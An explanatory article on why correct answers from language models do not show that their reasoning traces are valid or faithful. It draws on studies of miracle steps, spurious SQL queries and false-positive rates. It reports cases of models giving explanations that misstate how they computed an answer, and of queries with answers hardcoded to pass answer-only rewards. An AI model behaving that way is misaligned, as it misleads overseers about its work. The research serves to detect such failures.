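# Correct answers and faithful reasoning traces in language models

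## What is a reasoning trace, and what can be claimed about it?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, calculating what is likely to come next given everything so far. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text, and during training it picks up its own ways of solving problems instead of having them programmed by hand. These methods are spread over the billions of calculations that go into each word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

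Given an arithmetic problem, a language model may write out intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers call this readable text a chain of thought. Early on, users had to ask for one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought, often a long one, without being asked.

Writing out steps can help a language model compute its answer. A model of the usual design does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text, so within one such pass it struggles with tasks that require searching until it finds something and then stopping. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that writing gets around this limit because the model can put down a partial result and read it back as input to the next pass. They cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that, under idealised assumptions, a model that may write t(n) pieces of text on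 a problem of size n can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) t(n) steps. This does not establish that the written steps contributed to any particular answer.

A reasoning trace is the recorded intermediate material behind an answer. It can be a chain of thought, a program or a log. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who wants to know which region earned the most per active customer, on average, in the previous quarter, with trial accounts left out. A model could reply with a paragraph of reasoning and the name of a region. It could write a database query for a machine to run, in which case the query is the trace. Or it could work as an agent, calling a series of tools (to list the tables, run a query, open a spreadsheet) and leaving a log of each call and its result.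 A machine can rerun the query or replay the log, but a paragraph of prose usually needs a reader. One answer can also have two traces that disagree. Dutta and Moharir describe a rationale in which trial accounts are listed as excluded, although the query that ran included them.

### Three claims about one answer

Someone given a model's answer and its reasoning trace might make three different claims about them. The first is that the answer is correct, meaning that it matches the reference answer or passes the task's check. The second is that the trace is valid, meaning that its steps are sound by the rules of the domain and lead to the stated answer. The third is that the trace is causally faithful, meaning that it reflects the information and steps the model relied on to reach the answer. None of these claims implies another, though people easily move from one to the next.

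Nwadike and colleagues distinguish between valid and faithful traces. They define a valid trace as one whose steps are "locally correct under the rules of a given problem domain" and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A faithful trace reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. They add that a faithful trace can still be incorrect, since a model may rely on a mistake. They think validity supports a claim that a model reasons well more directly than faithfulness does, and they tie faithfulness to how good the trace is as an explanation.

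Correctness, validity and causal faithfulness also require different evidence. An answer key is enough to check correctness. Checking validity requires the problem, the written steps and some knowledge of the domain, and a program can often do it by redoing the arithmetic or running a formal proof through a proof checker. Reading the trace cannot establish causal faithfulness, because the claim is about the model and the trace contains only what the model wrote. Testing that claim requires altering the steps to see whether the answer changes, or looking inside the model.

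### Cancelling the sixes

Striking out both 6s in the fraction 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the right answer, but the step is invalid. The 6 in 16 means six and the 6 in 64 means sixty, and the rules of fractions allow cancelling common factors, not digits. A valid reduction divides the top and bottom by 16.

Mathematicians call this anomalous cancellation. According to Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation*, cancelling the shared digit gives the right value for exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 such fractions in which the numerator ends in the digit that begins the denominator and the denominator does not end in zero, so the method fails for the other 356. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/65 gives 1/5, but 16/65 is about 0.246.

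When a correct answer comes with an invalid trace, whether the trace is faithful depends on how its writer reached the answer. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from Haim Shapira, who "simplified" 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes while teaching a probability class. Shapira presumably knew the value by ordinary division. If so, his written step was unfaithful, because it had nothing to do with how he got the answer. A schoolchild who believes that digits cancel would write the same line, but it would be a faithful report of a bad method. A reader couldn't tell the two apart from that line, but could by giving them both 16/65, which only the child would simplify to 1/5.

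A language model that writes the line could be in either position, or it may have seen 16/64 = 1/4 often enough in training to produce the answer after any working, good or bad.

Models sometimes write solutions that reach the correct answer through a wrong step. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a paper about which training examples help a model, gives an example in which a reader called Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book, was on page 60 an hour ago, and wants to know how many hours of reading are left. The model correctly finds that 120 pages remain. It then calculates Jo's hourly pace as 60 − 90 = −30 pages, drops the minus sign without comment, and divides 120 by 30 to get the correct answer of 4 hours. This error is mild, and swapping two numbers would fix it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which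 a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73. This broken step is also evidence about faithfulness, because no written step yields 73, so the model must have got it at least partly from something it did not write down. We can't infer the same from the dropped minus sign in Jo's problem, because the model may well have worked exactly as it wrote.

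### Sound steps the model did not use, and sound steps to a wrong answer

The opposite case is harder to notice because the written explanation contains no errors. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. By identifying recognisable concepts in the model's internal activity and tracing how one leads to another, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum and the other determines its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is valid and the answer is correct, but the researchers found that the model had used a different calculation. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do sums without such help.

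The case is limited evidence about chains of thought because the model gave its account only afterwards, on request, so the account could not have helped produce the answer. The same work also examines actual chains of thought. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity representing the intermediate step, the square root of 64, and called the written reasoning faithful. On a problem that needed the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. This second finding is less firm because, by Anthropic's own account, the method captures only a fraction of a model's computation even on short prompts, so it may have missed the calculation.

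In pure arithmetic, a valid trace cannot end in a wrong answer if its steps start from the problem as set. A valid trace ends in a wrong answer only when something outside the steps goes wrong. For database questions, Dutta and Moharir list several possible causes: faulty data, failed execution, an ambiguous request, or a benchmark reference answer that is only one of several defensible readings. "Correct" in this literature means matching a particular answer key. Nwadike and colleagues point to audits of well-known test sets that found ambiguous questions and errors in the answer keys, and correcting these could change the models' scores and even their ranking.

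### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Researchers trying to explain the decisions of language systems faced a version of this problem before reasoning models existed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized their field for confusing plausible explanations, which convince people, with faithful ones, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes explanations after the fact and is trained on explanations written by humans. The component learns to write explanations like a person's, but nothing in its training ties them to how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about uses like predicting whether an offender will reoffend, where a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation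 for the model's real grounds may be worse off than one who gets no explanation.

An explanation can help its users without being faithful to how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words on which its decision rested. In fact, it highlights random content words when its decision is right and random punctuation marks when its decision is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent what mattered to the model.

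From this they conclude that human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was true to it would not need the explanation. That seems right for unaided readers, but less so for someone with tools for inspecting the model's internals. Anthropic's work on addition is an attempt to get partial access to the computation without relying on the model's own account.

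*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it is convincing, whether or not the model was right, which also separates plausibility from correctness. Plausibility differs from validity too, because validity is a property of the steps and plausibility depends on the reader. The two are easy to confuse when a chain of thought reads well. A room of engineering students missed the error in Shapira's cancelled sixes for ninety seconds, while a correct proof can leave most readers unconvinced.

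Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will depart from what the model did. A critic can therefore always find a counterexample, and they thought a strictly faithful explanation would probably never be found. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. The degree remains hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly and instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions, with results that can differ from one task or model to the next.

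### What else people mean by "faithful"

Another difficulty is that authors use "faithful" for several other relations. Dutta and Moharir call a trace "operator-faithful" if its operations preserve the computation the user asked for, which is faithfulness to the request. A query that adds up total revenue when the analyst wanted revenue per customer fails this test, even if it is the query that ran and produced the answer.

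Research on summaries and dialogue measures faithfulness against a source text. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (2023) counts output as unfaithful when the input does not support it. The same idea applies when a system retrieves documents and answers from them. A model could answer from what it learned in training and cite a document that happens to agree. Its answer would be faithful to the document, but the citation would misrepresent where the answer came from.

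Some authors use "faithful" to mean something close to "valid". *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) ties the term to valid reasoning in the logician's sense. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* classifies Jo's −30 pages as unfaithful reasoning, although the visible error is a subtraction done the wrong way round, and the printed solution does not settle whether the model relied on that subtraction. Two papers can each report a rate of faithful answers but measure quite different things, so it helps to look up what the authors checked before comparing the rates.

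From here on, "faithful" on its own means causally faithful, or true to what the model relied on. "Operator-faithful" keeps Dutta and Moharir's meaning and is one of their seven criteria for a trace. Steps are "valid" if they follow the rules of their domain and lead to the answer. A statement is "supported" by a source text if it agrees with that text.

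## Why does a correct answer not show that the account behind it is right?

Different calculations can give the same result. For example, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4, so someone who knows only that the inputs were 2 and 2 and the output was 4 can't tell whether the rule was addition or multiplication. Trying 3 and 3 would show which it was, because addition gives 6 and multiplication gives 9.

On any one input, many different computations in a language model would produce the correct answer, so a correct answer rules out only those that would have produced something else. A reasoning trace describes one particular computation, and the correct answer gives no more reason to accept that description than a description of any other computation with the same output. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses and is not enough to choose between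 them. The problem affects both validity and causal faithfulness.

People who train models sometimes assume, for convenience, that a correct answer means the account behind it is right. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) describes teaching a model to write SQL, the standard language for database queries, by running each query and rewarding the model when the result is right. It includes the sentence "we assume that if the answer is correct, so is the code". This assumption often holds, and it means nobody has to read the queries. When it fails, there is no error message, because the faulty query still ran and returned the right answer.

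### One question, four queries

Suppose an analyst asks which region has the highest revenue per non-trial customer. North has two non-trial customers, with revenues of 900 and 700. South has two, with revenues of 500 and 400, and a trial customer with revenue of 100. The correct query excludes the trial customer, averages the rest by region and returns North, which has 800 per customer compared with South's 450.

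A query that adds up all revenue also returns North, with 1,600 against 1,000. A query that takes the average without excluding trial customers returns North too, as does one that picks the region with the largest single customer. We have to change the data to tell these queries apart. The table shows what each one returns on the original data and after two separate changes, with North's figure first.

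| Query | Original data | Two more paying South customers at 450 each | Three North trial customers with no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per non-trial customer (right) | North (800, 450) | North (800, 450) | North (800, 450) |
| Total revenue | North (1,600, 1,000) | South (1,600, 1,900) | North (1,600, 1,000) |
| Average per customer, trials included | North (800, 333) | North (800, 380) | South (320, 333) |
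| Largest single customer | North (900, 500) | North (900, 500) | North (900, 500) |

The extra South customers expose the query that totals revenue, but not the one that fails to exclude trials. The extra trial customers expose the second query but not the first. The query for the largest customer gives the correct answer on all three databases, and it would take something like a South customer at 1,000 to expose it.

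A more detailed answer rules out more wrong queries. There are only two regions, so a wrong query can easily return the right one. If the analyst had also asked for the revenue figure, the totalling query would have failed on the original data, returning 1,600 instead of 800. The query that included trials would still have passed, because North had no trial customers.

Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) report in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* that a model got the right answer from a wrong query. The question was how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, but the query counted distinct orders. In the database the model could see, every buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10. The researchers then ran the query on an altered copy in which two customers had placed five orders between them. The correct count there was 12, and the query returned 15.

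### Four combinations of answer and trace

An answer can be correct or wrong, and its trace can be valid or invalid, so there are four combinations. All four can occur with the revenue question.

| | Valid trace | Invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | The query averages over non-trial customers and returns North. | The query totals all revenue and returns North on the original data. |
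| **Wrong answer** | The query averages over non-trial customers and returns North, but the answer key has South because its author totalled the revenue after the two South customers joined. | The query totals all revenue and returns South after the two South customers join. |

The analyst wants a correct answer with a valid trace. When the answer is wrong and the trace is invalid, the analyst can detect the error with an answer key and then use the trace to find the fault. For example, anyone who reads the query can see that it computes a total when the question asked for an average.

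Checking answers against a key does not catch an invalid trace that ends in a correct answer. Dutta and Moharir call this case Correct Answer / Invalid Trace, and their CAIT rate is the share of correct answers that have invalid traces. It also occurs in mathematics, as with Jo's reading speed of −30 pages an hour. The invalid trace may not matter for a question that nobody will ask again. But Dutta and Moharir point out that the same query may fail when the data changes or when someone asks a closely related question. An analyst who saves the totalling query and runs it again next quarter, after two customers have joined in the South, will report the wrong region.

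A valid trace can lead to an answer that is marked wrong when the answer key is mistaken, and the keys for database questions contain many mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of two widely used collections of database questions with reference queries. SQL experts found errors, including ambiguous questions, in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 examples in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries are public. One question asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The reference query swaps the two numbers and so searches northern Ukraine, which means a model that put them in the right order would be marked wrong.

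The experts also corrected the errors in a sample of 100 BIRD questions, and the researchers retested 16 systems on the corrected sample. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

A system can also pass a question whose reference answer is wrong. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports a check of the reference answers in the development set of Spider, an older collection of database questions. The checkers found faults in the reference answers to 183 questions that the tested system had failed and 62 that it had passed. In those 62 cases, either the system had made the same mistake as the reference answer or the mistake did not affect the result on that database.

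Even a reference query can return the right answer through a wrong computation. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the BIRD benchmark, in which a question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query should exclude two test results, "-" and "+-", but a logic error makes it exclude only "-". On the benchmark's database, it still returns 28 August 1989, the same date as a model's query that excludes both.

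### How much evidence is a right answer?

A right answer is still evidence that the method behind it is sound. How strong the evidence is depends mostly on how often an unsound method would have given the right answer too. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that before seeing any answers, we think a model's method for some type of question is as likely to be sound as unsound. Suppose also that a sound method gives the right answer 95% of the time, allowing for slips and bad data, and an unsound one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method is sound after one right answer is

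(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76.

After right answers to three independent questions, it is

(0.5 × 0.95³) / (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.30³) ≈ 0.97.

The questions have to be independent. Running one fixed query three times on the same data would leave the probability at 0.76, because a wrong query that gave the right answer once will give it again. The 30% figure matters just as much. If an unsound method gave the right answer 80% of the time, one right answer would raise the probability only to 0.54, and three to 0.63.

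Rai and colleagues measured this rate for one kind of task. They put realistic bugs into correct queries on artificial retail databases and counted how often the buggy queries still returned the right result. With 50 customers in the database, the rate was 29.2%, close to the invented figure. With 500 customers, it was only 0.8%, and putting that rate into the formula gives a probability of 0.99 after a single right answer. The rate also varied widely from bug to bug, so a right answer can be good evidence against one mistake but poor evidence against another. In their main set of test questions, queries that ignored corrections to invoices returned the right result 69.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for queries that averaged over items instead of orders.

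A query that has the answer written into it as a constant always passes on the database the answer came from, however large that database is. If this were the only unsound method, a right answer would slightly lower the probability that the method was sound, from 0.50 to 0.49, because sound methods, unlike these queries, sometimes give wrong answers. Rai and colleagues wrote 1,302 such queries. All of them passed on the original databases, but none passed on hidden copies with altered data.

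### Spurious programs and test suites

Before large language models wrote queries, researchers ran into this problem in semantic parsing, the task of turning a question into a small program that a machine can run on a table or database. Experts need a lot of time to write the right programs for thousands of training questions, so some researchers trained their parsers on only questions and answers and counted any program that produced the right answer as a success. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, call a program spurious if it produces the right answer by coincidence and does not reflect the meaning of the question.

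A program can reach the correct answer by the wrong method. For example, suppose a table of race results is used to answer the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The answer is Thailand, in 2007. A correct program finds the first-place finishes and takes the last one. One spurious program takes the first-place finish with the longest time. It also returns Thailand, because the win there was in a relay, which took longer than the 400-metre race that was the other win. Another spurious program takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts one, and looks up the venue for 2007.

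Spurious programs, which reach the right answer by the wrong steps, are very common. Pasupat and Liang searched for every program up to a fixed size that gave the right answer, and found about 25,000 per question on average. As programs get longer, their number grows much faster than the number of different answers they can give, so more and more programs give the same answer. Not all of the 25,000 were spurious. For questions where the researchers had written a correct program by hand, an average of about 3,000 programs behaved just like it on the test tables. The same thing can be computed correctly in many ways, so a trace is not invalid just because it differs from the reference.

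To remove the spurious programs, the researchers made new tables by resampling the entries in each column. They ran all the programs on these tables, chose the five that would best distinguish the programs, and asked crowd workers for the right answers. They discarded programs that disagreed with the workers. On one new table, the right answer is China, but the longest-time program returns Germany. The program that subtracts a year still returns China on that table, so another table is needed to rule it out.

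The method threw out every program for 11.3% of the questions and the correct programs for 9%, because workers made mistakes, some data was odd, and people read the questions differently. On the remaining questions, it removed 92.1% of the spurious programs.

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, used the same idea to score SQL queries. Ideally, an evaluator would know whether a model's query q and the reference query g return the same result on every possible database w:

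q(w) = g(w) for all w.

No procedure can decide for every pair of queries whether the two always return the same results. Comparing results on one database is easy but accepts too many wrong queries, and comparing the text of the queries rejects correct ones that are worded differently. Zhong and colleagues therefore compare results on a set of databases, which they call a test suite. For each reference query, they generate about 94 near misses, each with one change, such as "greater than 34" in place of "at least 34", or a missing condition. They then create random databases and keep each one on which the reference returns a different result from a near miss that no earlier database had caught. This leaves an average of 42 databases per question, and the model's query has to return the same result as the reference on all of them.

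On average, 6.5% of all queries that 21 systems produced for Spider's development set matched the reference on the original database but failed the test suites, rising to 11.0% among the hardest questions. Rai and colleagues ran Spider's test suites on eight published systems and found that between 8.1% and 14.9% of the answers that had passed on the original database failed on another. They treat these figures as upper limits, because some failures come from ties or ambiguous reference queries.

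A query can pass a test suite without being equivalent to the reference query. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that one could always write a query that passes but differs from the reference only in extreme cases. Klopfenstein and colleagues make this harder by using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for a small database on which the two queries disagree. On BIRD, this check lowered the measured accuracy of ten systems by between 9.8 and 13.5 percentage points.

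Only part of that fall comes from wrong queries that had returned the right answer by luck. The researchers examined 50 of the disagreements for one system and judged the system's query to be at fault in only 26% of them. In another 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the rest the reference query was at fault. Testing on more databases makes it easier to detect that two queries differ, but someone still has to work out which one fits the question.

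### Is repeated success enough?

Repeated success is good evidence about a method, as the rise from 0.76 to 0.97 shows. A few hundred right answers to independent questions would leave little doubt that a model could handle questions of that type. It may then seem unnecessary to examine the model's reasoning, just as few people want to see a pocket calculator's working.

When a model answers a question by writing a database query, the query is the trace, and running it on 42 databases tests that trace. Asking the model 42 questions tests the model instead, because it writes a new trace each time, and the results don't test the trace it will write for the next question. Suppose a model gets 95 out of 100 revenue questions right, 90 with sound queries and 5 by luck. Its score would be the same if all 95 queries were sound, so an analyst who has one of those answers can't tell from the score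 whether it was one of the five.

The calculation also assumed that the model uses the same method for every question. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model may recall an answer it saw in training, complete a familiar pattern, or work the problem out in steps, and that a high average score does not show which of these it did on a given question. A model could work out most of its answers and recall the rest, yet give the same kind of explanation for all of them.

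Causal faithfulness is even harder to infer from a record of correct answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the 1, but it had calculated the sum another way. If both methods always give the right sum, a right answer is equally likely under either. By Bayes' rule, then, no number of right answers changes the probability that the model used one method rather than the other.

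The model is usually right, and that alone can give the analyst good reason to believe that the answer is North. But its record doesn't show whether the comparison leaves out trial customers, so she has to read the query before telling her colleagues that it does.

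## How often do correct answers come with unsound reasoning?

Human reviewers found unsound reasoning behind 38% of one small model's correct answers to mathematics problems. The rate varies with the model, the problems and how strict the reviewers are. Researchers who study mathematical reasoning call a solution with a correct answer but unsound reasoning a false positive, because a checker that looks only at the final answer passes it. Their false positive rate is a version of the CAIT rate.

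### Six kinds of false positive

The 38% comes from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, by Mang, Chen and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct, then collected its solutions to 170 problems from four competition-style mathematics sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google, drafted a list of ways unsound reasoning had led to correct answers. Four annotators with university training in advanced mathematics read the solutions and revised the list. The annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of the 403 solutions with correct answers.

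The final list has six types. The counts come from the annotators' reading of the small model's solutions.

| Type | What the model does | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Takes a step without checking that it is allowed | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses a wrong method that happens to give the right number | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
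| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and asserts a rule for all of them | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it even for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes disconnected or invalid steps, then suddenly the right result | Writes x = 1003 after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes something unproved that happens to hold | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
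| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that does not affect what the question asks for | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

Some of these failures are worse than others. Neglected preconditions, overgeneralisation and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 cases, and in all three the model relies on something true without showing it. An examiner marking a proof would take off points, but someone who only wanted the number might accept the working. If the same proportions held among the 152 unsound solutions, counting only the other three types would lower the rate from 38% to about 17%. The 17% is rough, partly because one solution can contain several types of failure.

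In one such solution, the model must find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation. After two guesses fail, it gives the correct answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks this pair only for n = 1. Then, while arguing that no other pair works, it calculates f(f(n)) as n² instead of n.

False positives were more common on the harder problems. Mang and colleagues also had the annotators read solutions from a second version of the model, trained with a reward that scored the reasoning steps. Across the two versions, the annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 14% of solutions with correct answers on MATH500, the easiest of the four sets. The rate was 41% on AIME2024, 45% on AMC2023 and 53% on OlympiadBench.

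### Where miracle steps come from

A model that writes a miracle step may be recalling the answer from its training. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its top 64 candidate answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other types of false positive.

Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. With 64 guesses, the model succeeded on between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the set. The hardest problems were difficult for it even with working, since it got fewer than 20% of them right in a single attempt.

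The researchers think memorisation probably contributes to miracle steps, but they describe the link as a correlation. If the probe used the 21 miracle-step cases in the table, the 20-point difference is about four cases. The probe also shows only that the model could produce an answer without intermediate steps, and it may not have done so in the solution the annotators read. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2026) offers some support from experiments on other models, which put misleading cues in the reasoning and corrupted the answers the models recall. It concludes that the models reason and recall at the same time.

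### Leading models

Mang and colleagues then gave four leading models from 2025 one attempt at each of 32 questions. They picked questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. People checked the leading models' reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers | Unsound among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 | 14% |
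| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that are prone to this failure, so a random sample of questions would probably give lower rates. The counts are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's rate on questions like these is wide, from roughly 5% to 30%. The researchers add that o4-mini often left out steps, which made its working hard to assess and may have raised its rate.

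One of the questions describes a triangle of numbers and asks for the last digit of the sum of its 2023rd row. Gemini and Claude both worked through the early rows, found the same digit for rows 1 and 21, and concluded that the pattern repeats. It does repeat every 20 rows, because row n adds up to 2ⁿ − n, but one match does not prove that. Whether this is unsound reasoning or just an incomplete proof depends on what the reader expects from the working.

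Nobody appears to have published a human-checked rate for a model released in 2026. *RIGHT ANSWERS, WRONG REASONS* (2026) reports a mismatch between answer and reasoning in 38% of 480 evaluations on puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. That figure includes both correct answers from flawed reasoning and wrong answers from sound reasoning, and a model did the judging, so it can't be compared with the 38% for the small model.

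### More attempts, more lucky answers

Researchers often let a model attempt a problem many times. The usual score, pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts gives the correct answer. Suppose that on one problem each attempt has a probability s of being a sound solution, and a probability u of reaching the correct answer unsoundly. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one correct answer is

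1 − (1 − s − u)^N,

but the probability of at least one sound solution is only

1 − (1 − s)^N.

If the model cannot solve the problem soundly, s is 0. With u = 0.01, the probability of at least one correct answer then rises from 1% with one attempt to 92% with 256, while the probability of a sound solution stays at zero.

Models can solve some problems soundly if they get enough attempts. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions from several Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models. When only sound solutions counted, accuracy still generally rose with the number of attempts, but extra attempts did not close the gap with the higher accuracy based on answers alone.

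The gap was especially wide for pass@N. Users usually want one answer, so a system may use best-of-N, in which a second model scores all the attempts and the system submits the highest-scoring one. Pass@N seems to show how well best-of-N could work with a perfect scorer. On AIME problems, Wang and colleagues found that pass@N was far above best-of-N when they checked only the answers, but the difference shrank when people checked the reasoning. Much of the apparent room for improvement therefore came from correct answers with unsound reasoning.

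Mang and colleagues found a large gap on AIME2024 too. For 26.7% of problems, at least one of their small model's 1,024 attempts was a correct solution that Gemini accepted as sound. The model's ordinary pass rate was 31.2 percentage points higher. The rate for sound solutions levelled off at around 64 attempts, while the ordinary rate kept rising.

A larger model did not necessarily have fewer false positives. Wang and colleagues found a lower rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics than for a general-purpose 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. The researchers did not test models that write long chains of thought, so their results may not apply to current reasoning models.

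### Training on right and wrong traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked instead whether correct traces lead to correct answers. They used questions about short texts, with traces that a program could check. One text lists the jobs of Morus Hasratyan, who worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The question is who else employed him while he was at the university. A correct trace first classifies the relation between the two periods as "during", then quotes the fact about the museum.

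The researchers trained some copies of two small models on correct traces, and other copies on traces that contained the wrong relation and an irrelevant fact but were always followed by the correct answer. One copy trained on the flawed traces called the relation "overlap", cited a job at an air force college in 1959, and still named the correct museum.

Training on correct traces did not consistently improve the models' answers. On questions about overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B got 63.9% right after training on wrong traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. On questions people typed into a search engine, it got 26.3% right after training on correct traces and 20.3% after training on wrong ones. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises, it did best after training on answers without traces.

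Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems. This could mean that the trace and the answer were both correct on 28% of problems, or that only 28% of correct traces ended in a correct answer. They word it the second way on the project's web page, but that cannot be true for bAbI, where the trace and answer were both correct on 22.6% of problems and the answer alone was correct on another 71.5%. Only about 6% of answers were wrong, so even if they all followed correct traces, about four-fifths of the correct traces ended in correct answers.

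The 71.5% is more striking because the model had trained only on correct traces, yet about three-quarters of its correct answers came after a trace that failed the check. The check is strict, though, because every step has to match the reference. In the Hasratyan example, Qwen's trace labeled the relation "equal" instead of "during", but it quoted the right fact and the answer was correct. That trace is much closer to sound than the one about the air force college.

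The researchers also ran a statistical test, found no significant link between the correctness of the trace and that of the answer, and concluded that the two are independent. The lack of a significant link is not enough to show independence. The test also covered only models trained on wrong traces paired with correct answers, and that training rewards a model for writing a trace that does not support its answer.

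Larger models can also write correct steps and then give the wrong answer. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a test in which models work through logic problems whose operators have unfamiliar names. At one level of difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers, and its steps were correct in all 31 cases.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, with 25 people seeing each kind. One group read long traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and two groups read summaries or explanations of those traces. The last group read the short traces that the program built. Each person saw five questions with answers and traces, and rated statements about them from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, people gave the program's traces 4.86 and R1's traces 3.31. They also found R1's traces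 much more mentally demanding.

Yet R1's traces were the best for training all but one of the models in this part of the experiment, and the program's traces were the worst. Traces that help a model learn to answer may therefore be poor explanations for people. These ratings, like other human ratings of explanations, measure how plausible a trace seems, not whether it reflects what caused the answer. The questions headed "faithfulness" asked only whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the text.

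### Disturbing the question

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, tried to make a model's reasoning go wrong while its answer stayed right. The model gives its answer before its reasoning. One version of their method inserts random pieces of text into the question, then repeatedly replaces them, using the model's internal calculations to find replacements that change the reasoning as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. A second version keeps the words but slightly changes the numbers that represent them inside the model.

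In their main example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. The altered question contains several meaningless insertions, including "amps-bal" just before "and Jessica has 2". A version of DeepSeek R1 correctly answers 16. Its reasoning then treats Amps-bal as a fourth person with 2 balloons, gets 18, and states that the two numbers disagree.

The researchers found that problems requiring several steps or common sense were more vulnerable than logic problems, and that some altered questions also worked on GPT models. But they searched for alterations that would cause this failure, so their success rate doesn't show how often it happens with ordinary questions. The balloon example is also debatable, because someone might reasonably read "amps-bal and Jessica" as two people with 2 balloons each.

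Asking a model for its answer first makes it easier to disturb only the reasoning, but the experiment then tests only explanations written after the answer, like Claude's account of its addition. These explanations are often poor even when nobody has altered the question. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) found that explanations written to fit a given answer often failed to match the reference reasoning, including on questions the model could answer correctly by itself.

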